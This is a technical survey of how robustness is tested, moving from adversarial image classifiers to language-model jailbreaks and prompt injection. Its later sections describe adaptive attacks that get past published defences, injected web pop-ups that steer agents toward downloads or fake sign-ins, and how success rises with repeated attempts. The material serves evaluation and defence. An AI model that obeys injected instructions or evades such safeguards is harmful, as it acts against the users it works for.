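Training against attacks has produced the best measured results. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ALOE, which trains on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' detector, ATD, adds unfamiliar examples from a generator. Its AUROC was 86.2% when the unfamiliar images were attacked, far above the other results in their comparison. However, the attack was PGD with a single random start, and a stronger attack could lower the score. *RODEO* (2025) reports stronger attacks on another detector trained this way, which learns one CIFAR-10 class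 at a time. Its average AUROC fell from 87.4% to 70.2% under PGD with 1,000 steps and to 69.3% under AutoAttack.

Other designers prove a limit on what the attacker can achieve. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) follows ranges of numbers through the network, as in the verification of classifiers, to find a ceiling on its confidence anywhere near an unfamiliar image. That method needs a shallow network, which makes the classifier less accurate. Meinke and colleagues avoid the problem in their detector, ProoD, by leaving the classifier alone and adding a small second network that estimates the probability $p$ that an image is familiar. With $K$ classes, the combined probability of class $y$ is

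$$p\cdot P_{\text{classifier}}(y)+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

If $p$ is low, every class gets a probability near $1/K$, however confident the classifier is. Suppose there are ten classes and the ranges prove that no permitted change can raise $p$ above 0.3. The combined confidence then can't exceed $0.3+0.7\times0.1$, or 37%.

ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network, and its second network increased the memory needed by less than a third. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, ProoD's AUROC was 98.3% without an attack. It is proven to stay at or above 53.3% under any attack with a budget of 0.01, and the strongest attack tried lowered it to 54.1%. The ordinary network's AUROC fell to 0.3% at the same budget.

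The guarantee covers only unfamiliar images, so an attacker can still make the classifier mislabel a familiar one. Meinke and colleagues also found that neither ProoD nor any other current method could guarantee a useful detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Newer work tests detectors more severely. *GraphRectify* (2026) attacks the classifier and detector together, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each detector using that detector's own score, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%.

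A detector can also make attacks harder without stopping them. Carlini and Wagner had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to evade the one based on randomised runs. Attackers who can't study the detector may do much worse. ATD's AUROC stayed between 86.5% and 92.8% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested it with one-step attacks prepared on other detectors, even with both kinds of image altered. But an attacker who knows the type of detector can train a substitute. Carlini and Wagner did this for the detector with an extra class, using different training images from the defender's, and 98% of their attacks succeeded.

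## What does a pass at 8/255 leave untested?

The standard test lets an attacker change each brightness value in an image by at most 8/255 of the full range, but real attackers rarely have a reason to stay within that limit. They can crop or rotate the image, cover part of it or choose a different one, and a network that resists attacks at 8/255 may resist these changes poorly. The limit can also be too generous, because some images altered within it no longer match their labels.

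### What attackers may do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit and by whether they have to start from a given input.

| Kind of action | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can see the difference | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match illegally |
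| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Disguising a banned visitor's face while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, someone streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, and a program looks for copies of the match to shut down. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable but may crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, as pirates already do. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and put up with obvious changes.

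Even a much milder change exceeds the 8/255 limit. Suppose the pirate shifts the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which no viewer would notice. Where a white glove with a brightness of 220 meets a background of 40, a pixel changes by 180 steps, more than 22 times the limit.

The 8/255 test comes closest to an attack in which people cannot tell the changed image from the original. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case of this in 2018. A subtle attack can be easier to deny and go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can still try a crude one. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag.

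Spammers and malware authors also choose their own starting point, whereas the attacker in the standard test must start from a random photograph. If a network's robust accuracy is 75%, an attacker who can try ten random photographs has a 94% chance of fooling it by altering at least one of them. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. At the clean accuracies Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, this takes about 21 pictures on average for the ordinary network and 8 for the adversarially trained one, so the defence makes this attack easier.

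### Changes outside the budget

Besides the L-infinity norm, researchers use the L0 norm, which counts the values that change; the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes; and the L2 norm, which measures the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The table compares three changes to a CIFAR-10 image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
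|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 255/255 |
| Every value rises by 20 steps | 3,072 | 240.9 | 4.35 | 20/255 |

The white dot has almost the same L2 length as the largest change allowed at 8/255, but it is 32 times the L-infinity limit. A sticker on an object is similar, since it changes a few pixels by a lot. Brightening the whole picture by 20 steps also exceeds the limit, although it doesn't hide any of it.

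A network that withstands attacks within its budget can still fail outside it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 89% accuracy within its budget of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change background pixels freely, but not the strokes of the digit or the pixels next to them. Gilmer and colleagues also drew lines at random angles across the digits, which requires no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

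Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, list other ways researchers had found to exploit weaknesses in the same defence, such as adding a constant to every pixel, rotating the digit by 20° before the attack, and flipping just five random pixels. Under such slightly broader threat models, the defended network could do worse than an equivalent undefended one.

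The cause is probably the rounding that also made this network fragile in noise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a similar network and found that its first layer ignores brightness below a threshold. An attacker who can change a few pixels by a large amount can push those pixels past the threshold. Their network was 91.1% accurate under L-infinity attacks, but only 12.1% under L1 attacks and 11.3% under L2 attacks. The threshold also masks gradients, because a black pixel doesn't affect the loss until it crosses the threshold. Gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks therefore made the network look robust, while attacks that use only its predictions revealed the weakness.

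### Can one network resist several kinds of change?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that resistance to one kind of change can rule out resistance to another. Their proof uses an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features are mostly random noise, but each correlates very slightly with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 when the label is +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. The table shows what two attackers can do when the label is +1.

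| What the classifier uses | L-infinity attacker moves every feature by 0.04 | L1 attacker moves features by 2 in total |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | It falls from 1 to 0.96, and the answer stays the same | It falls from 1 to −1, and the answer flips |
| The sum of the weak features | It falls from 200 to −200, and the answer usually flips | It falls from 200 to 198, and the answer almost always stays the same |

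Each classifier resists one attacker and fails against the other. Combining the features doesn't help, because any classifier's average error rate over the two attacks is provably at least 50%, no better than guessing. A similar result holds for L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts, which can move the strong feature to another place in the picture. Real photographs are far more complicated than this task, so the proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not that they are unavoidable in practice.

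Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity and L1 attacks. The L-infinity budget was 4/255, half the usual one. The L1 budget was 2,000/255, or about 7.8, which is enough to turn two black pixels white. They trained one network on whichever attack did more damage to each image.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
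| Against L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against the worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The last column counts an image as correct only if both attacks fail on it. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores. The jointly trained network fell 5 points short of that but scored far higher than the network trained only against L-infinity attacks.

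That network also had only 8.9% accuracy when the attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30° and shift it by up to 3 pixels. Training against rotations and shifts raised this to 82.5%, but the resulting network had 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. A network trained against both kinds of attack reached 65.7% when the attacker could choose either.

An attacker may also combine two kinds of change. Using half of the permitted rotation and half of the pixel budget lowered that network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered the other jointly trained network's accuracy by less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, mixing L-infinity and L1 changes would do no more damage than the stronger attack alone, because the classifier's score moves in proportion to the change. This argument doesn't apply to rotation, because rotating a picture doesn't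 simply add a fixed amount to each pixel.

Several results from 2026 show the same weakness in newer networks. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking with several kinds of change. Their accuracy averaged 12.3 points below their L-infinity score across all kinds, and 23.5 points below it on the worst kind. L1 attacks lowered accuracy the most. (The paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points in its results.) The L1 test used only one attack method, so the true losses could be larger.

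Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends heavily on the maximum strength tested, because an attacker who can choose the strength will choose the greatest.

Researchers now often report union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks alike. *S2O* (2026) points out that this figure can't exceed the lowest of the three separate scores. In one setting, it uses budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. In *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a network that chooses between specialised parts for each image raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 15.86% to 18.23%. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, its union accuracy was 39.65%, against 73.58% on clean images.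 Training against several norms helps, but a large share of the images that a network classifies correctly without an attack are still misclassified under at least one of the three.

### One point on a curve

Even for a single norm, a score at 8/255 is one point on a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image $x$, the height of the curve at budget $\varepsilon$ is

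$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images with } d(x)>\varepsilon$$

Suppose the smallest changes that fool network A on five images are 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11, in units of 1/255, and those that fool network B are 4, 7, 15, 20 and 30. At 8/255, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 60%. At 12/255, A has 0% and B still has 60%. A ranking at 8/255 would put A first, although an attacker allowed slightly larger changes could fool it on every image.

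Real rankings also change with the attack budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked networks with AutoAttack at budgets other than those used by RobustBench. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two. The researchers also note that available benchmarks don't cover sparse changes, which alter only a few pixels.

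The accuracy curve comes from attacks that look for the smallest change to each image that makes the network misclassify it, so a single run gives the accuracy at every budget. Each network is then ranked by how far its curve falls below the best result that any tested network achieves at each budget. The ranking doesn't require choosing a single budget, but it still depends on the choice of norm and on which networks are compared.

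Galloway and colleagues warned in 2018 that "one score does not tell the full story" and that comparing defences by a single score rewards overfitting to one threat model. Designers who train and compete at 8/255 have little reason to test at 12/255.

### When the correct label changes

The standard test relies on the assumption that a change of up to 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that it sometimes does. They trained the CIFAR-10 network that now leads RobustBench, then asked people to label the attacked images it misclassified.

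There were 2,629 such images, including those the network misclassified without any attack. Three members of the research team labelled all of them and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, did the same. The three people then labelled the original versions.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

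Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network because the attack had, for example, made a deer look like a horse. The others no longer showed anything clearly. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

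The study supports the claim that some altered images no longer fit their labels, but its percentages are rough. It used only three raters, all from one research team, and assumed without testing that they would have labeled 7,371 of the images correctly. The raters also made mistakes on the original images, so the attack doesn't explain all of the 9.5-point shortfall from 100%. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how well people resist attack, because the attacker designed the images to fool the network. Images designed to fool these three people might have lowered their accuracy further.

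The network's corrected score, 79.49%, may be too high because it leaves out a photograph if the one altered version AutoAttack produced was invalid. Another change within 8/255 might fool the network while people still see the right object, and that would be a genuine failure.

The same researchers predicted how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For artificial images of perfect quality it is

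$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found from the experiments. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of $E$, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Even reaching the human level would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast AI chips of the time.

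The plateau is close to the estimate for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues see the two as consistent. The agreement could be partly luck. The plateau is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different limit. The estimate for people depends on the images that fooled one particular network.

Attacks on more robust networks are also more likely to fool people, according to earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with a pattern that looks meaningless to people. Most such patterns don't change a robust network's prediction, so the attacker has to change something that people also use to recognize the image. Invalid images therefore don't explain an ordinary network's 0% robust accuracy, but they make differences between the best networks harder to interpret.

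Later evidence points the same way but is slight. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw two pictures altered within 8/255 and chose from a short list of labels. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. This can show that such cases exist, but two pictures are too few to show how common they are.

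Larger budgets make the problem much worse. Carlini and colleagues note that L-infinity noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, every image can be turned into the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. There is no sharp limit below which every label stays correct, because even a small perturbation can change the correct label of a blurry picture that could be a cat or a dog.

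### The case for a fixed budget

Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits partly because they make claims testable. If a designer claims robustness to "small changes", critics can't refute the claim without first arguing about what counts as small. If the designer claims 70% accuracy at 8/255, anyone can refute it by finding changes within 8/255 that bring accuracy below 70%. An attack that uses larger changes or a different norm may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute that claim.

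Their other argument, that failure within the limit almost certainly means failure against more realistic attackers, is a matter of logic in some cases. If $S$ is the set of changes within 8/255 and $T$ is the set that a freer attacker may use, then

$$S\subseteq T\quad\Rightarrow\quad\max_{\delta\in S}L(f(x+\delta),y)\le\max_{\delta\in T}L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

A pirate who knows the detector and can edit every pixel of a video file can make any change within 8/255, and can also crop the video. A detector that fails at 8/255 therefore also fails against this pirate.

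The logic no longer holds if the real attacker lacks something that the test provides. A pirate who films a television screen can't control single pixels to within 8 steps, and the camera may destroy a delicate pattern. Malware authors must keep their program working when they edit it, so they can't freely adjust the numbers that a detector calculates from it. Carlini and colleagues say that small changes may be the wrong limit for malware. An attacker who doesn't know the network may miss changes that a white-box attack finds. In these cases, failure at 8/255 is a reason to test against the real attacker, who may succeed in a quite different way.

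A pass supports much weaker conclusions. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm limits as a toy problem and hoped the solutions would carry over to other problems. In practice, the best solutions trained directly on the norm in question and did not seem to carry over. Tramèr and Boneh found a small benefit on CIFAR-10, where training against L-infinity attacks raised accuracy under L1 attacks from 0% to 16.4%, and under rotations and shifts from 5.9% to 8.9%. On MNIST, it didn't raise accuracy under L1 attacks.

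### What a score must state

A network may score "74% robust" because it is strong or because the attack was weak. To interpret the score, a reader needs at least the following details, with examples from the network that leads RobustBench.

| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L-infinity | A network can resist one norm and fail under another |
| Budget | 8/255 | Accuracy and rankings change with the budget |
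| Attacker's knowledge | Full knowledge of the network | An attacker who knows less usually finds fewer errors |
| Attacks | The four attacks in AutoAttack, any wrong label | A weak attack makes the score too high |
| Compute | Standard settings, with up to 5,000 queries for Square Attack | A search may stop too early |

Carlini and colleagues also ask for clean accuracy, the attack's settings and a curve of accuracy against budget. They say that at 8/255, white-box attacks usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level, but attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. The number of steps is therefore hard to interpret unless the type of attack is also reported. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the network as one query, which allows a fairer comparison. Their own set of L2 attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13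 defences with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

The stated budget can also be wrong. Fort helped design a defence that combines a network's answers at several resolutions, and other researchers reported that an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit from the already altered image instead of the original. The total change therefore grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the error. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, though with a stronger version of the defence than the one they had attacked. A tester can catch this mistake by subtracting the original image from the final one and checking the largest difference.

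## How are language models tested against an attacker?

Testers of language models limit the attacker's number of attempts, computing power, access to the model and feedback after each attempt. They can't limit the size of the change to an input, as they do for images, because an attacker can usually send a language model any text. Some defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed collection failed more than 90% of the time once researchers adapted the attacks to them.

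### Why text has no 8/255

A small change is harder to define for text than for images. A pixel's brightness is a number, and changing it slightly rarely alters what a picture shows. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while a complete rewrite can keep its meaning. In most cases, the attacker also has no original text to stay close to.

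Text has no standard attack as reliable as PGD, because a gradient attack on text has to convert its result back into tokens, and a slight change of wording can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and gives the example of a well-known attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find 20 tokens.

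Without a common budget, each study sets its own limits:

| Limit | Strict version | Generous version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One per task | 200 per task |
| Computing power | A fixed number of queries | As much as the attack needs |
| Access | The model's written output | Its parameters and gradients |
| Feedback on the defence | None | A detector's score after every attempt |

Like the work of Athalye and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. It accepts defences that, like encryption, would take an impossible amount of computation to break, but not ones that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips.

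### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has prohibited, such as giving dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which can send messages, move money or delete files. A program can often check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Jailbreaks are harder to score, because scoring them requires judging whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often leave this judgment to another language model, but an attack can fool that model too, so *The Attacker Moves Second* checked its successful attacks by hand.

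An attack success rate is incomplete without a measure of usefulness, since an agent that refuses every task has a rate of 0%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but their tests used fixed collections of prompts or general-purpose attacks with little computing power. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they expected to work best. The automated attacks generated texts, scored the results and used the most promising texts to write new ones. Some used gradients, some trained a language model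 to write better attacks, and others used a search in which a language model suggested changes. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
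| Information hidden from the attacker | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Success rates for its fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, but the types of attack that worked without these added instructions also worked with them. MetaSecAlign was trained on known attacks, and this training gave little protection against new ones.

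The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks, models and attacks, and the attacker's access varied. When attacking a detector, the attacker saw its confidence score after each attempt, which a real service could hide. MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

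On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore survive a good automated attack and still be breakable. The result doesn't show that a typical expert is better than the automated search, because it pits one search against the combined efforts of hundreds of people. The researchers still consider detectors somewhat useful, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

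### Fixed and adaptive results in 2026

He et al. tested seven defences on AgentDojo with two small open models. Their adaptive attackers knew how the defence worked but could not see the model's parameters, and they revised their text after watching what the agent did. For each defence, the researchers compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, three defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

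Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Because adaptive attacks require a lot of resources, they ran those on only 40, which they picked from cases known to be vulnerable. Each of the 40 accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result.

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without one defence, Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content. They used harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The adaptive attackers could only send queries and read the responses.

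| Attack | Success without the guard | Success with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: plain requests | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| Fixed: jailbreaks prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive: X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| Adaptive: AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% |

The guard stopped most of the fixed attacks but barely changed AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate. The choice of model affected that rate far more. Without a guard, it was 30.3% on another model, GLM-5.2, and 19.4% on Kimi K3.

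Even two adaptive attacks can give very different impressions of a defence, and the one that uses more computing power isn't always the stronger test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a guard model that let through 3% of attacks from one automated search. The guard let through 19% of attacks from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

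With their own defences, He and colleagues kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%, and Le and colleagues reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 17.8%. These results are promising, but both groups ran the attacks themselves, as the designers of many earlier defences had.

### Web agents and misleading pages

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites on people's behalf. They built 360 pages with pop-ups that looked harmless but led to a download, a fake sign-in form or a request for permission. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

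The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its parameters. It could revise a page for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses. The researchers then tested the chosen page in three new runs. The average success rate was 92% for both kinds of agent.

That average says less about adaptation than it seems to, because the fixed versions of the pages already succeeded about 81% of the time with one kind of agent and 78% with the other. Most of the defences hardly worked at all. The attacker gained most from adapting when a defence had stopped many of the fixed pages:

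| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Results from fixed tests also depend on which collection the tester chooses. Several of the same defences reduced the attack success rate to nearly 0% on pop-ups from an older benchmark that state the harmful task openly.

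Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. It then stopped all of them but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups with one kind of agent and 77% with the other, up from 1%. The comparison used a fixed set of pages, so the retrained detector could still fail on pages adapted to evade it.

A limit on attempts may not restrict an attacker who can practise on another model. The pages adapted to Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on agents that used two other models with the same defences, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. The attacker had not queried those agents beforehand.

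### Success after several attempts

The formula used earlier for rare failures also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in several independent attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts can be weak protection against someone who keeps trying.

Some developers publish how often attacks succeed after several attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives rates for prompt injections after one and 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for an earlier model after one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports rates from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, tested as an agent that operates a computer screen.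 The last column gives the rate the formula would predict from the one-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen agent | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
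| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

All the measured rates are below the prediction because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed on the vulnerable task. The success rate after 100 attempts is therefore about 10%, while the formula predicts 63%. When the chance of success varies between tasks but not between attempts at the same task, the formula never underestimates the true rate.

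Anthropic's adaptive tests of Opus 5 show how large this effect can be. Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each task and succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in operating a computer screen. Despite these similar rates, the share of tasks with at least one success was more than four times as high in coding (13 of 40) as in screen operation (one of 14). If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that share would have been about two thirds in each test. All of the roughly 15 successful screen attacks were on one task, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

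Attempts can also depend on each other, which the formula doesn't account for. A slightly reworded version of a failed attack is likely to fail for the same reason, which keeps the success rate down. An attacker who learns from failures does better with each attempt, which can raise the success rate above the prediction. A defender who notices repeated attacks can block the attacker. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact task and risks detection with every attempt.

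But the tests could be harder. In the coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models and applied what it learned to Opus 5, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better. The rates for 15 attempts come from a test that used a fixed collection of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. That test wasn't adaptive, even though it allowed several attempts, because the attacks were fixed in advance.

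An attacker also does not always need repeated access to one victim. Anthropic notes that one injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 200 will obey, even though no user sees more than one attempt.

Test results depend on who the attacker is as well as on the number of attempts. Gray Swan reports more than 272,000 attempts in the public competition, which found successful attacks on every model tested. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. If these had been independent draws from the same kind of attack, they would show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 0.05%. That bound would not apply to other kinds of attack, and Willison warns that a more skilled attacker could still get through.

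Not all developers publish comparable figures. According to VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026, Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave one score for known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection test. OpenAI later reported results for GPT-5.6 separately by route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for injections sent directly in chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools or outside content.

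### When random variation becomes an attack

An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts without learning anything between them. Suppose someone rewords a request at random and 1% of the versions cause a failure. The model would score 99% on a test of robustness to random changes, but an attacker who tries 100 versions needs only one of them to succeed.

Repeating random attempts works much better on language models than on the image classifiers described earlier. In the linear example at 8/255, a random change had a chance of about $10^{-190}$ of causing an error, so no practical number of repetitions would help. When a single attempt on a language model succeeds 0.2% or 5% of the time, repetition is effective and takes little effort.

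Anthropic used a "Best-of-N" attacker of this general kind to test its browser extension for Claude. The attacker makes 100 attempts in each test environment. It tries and combines many techniques that have worked before, rather than only varying its attacks at random.

Testing the same text more than once can also help. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so Zhang and colleagues ran each page three times. Attacks involve chance too. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search twice against an undefended model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of only 0.62. A tester who runs a randomised attack once will therefore miss some failures that a second run would find.

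### Do several layers multiply the protection?

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two layers that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if their failures were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation between their failures were 0.5.

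Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and attacked the whole system. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks succeeded than separate measurements of the safeguards had predicted. The combination also rejected 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

Anthropic evaluated its safeguards together in a browser test with 129 tasks and ten attempts on each. One safeguard checks incoming material for injections, and another blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on 11 tasks without the safeguards and on none with them. With only 129 tasks tested, the failure rate on similar tasks could still be up to about 2%, and it could be higher against a better attacker.

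### Limits enforced outside the model

A system can also limit what untrusted text can make it do, whether or not the model recognises an attack. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) built a system in which ordinary program code, rather than the language model, decides which task to run and which actions to allow. Each input has a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions have the highest level, followed by the user's request, then documents, then web pages and tool results.

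When several inputs control an action, the action gets the lowest of their trust levels:

$$t_{\text{action}}=\min(t_1,t_2,\ldots,t_n)$$

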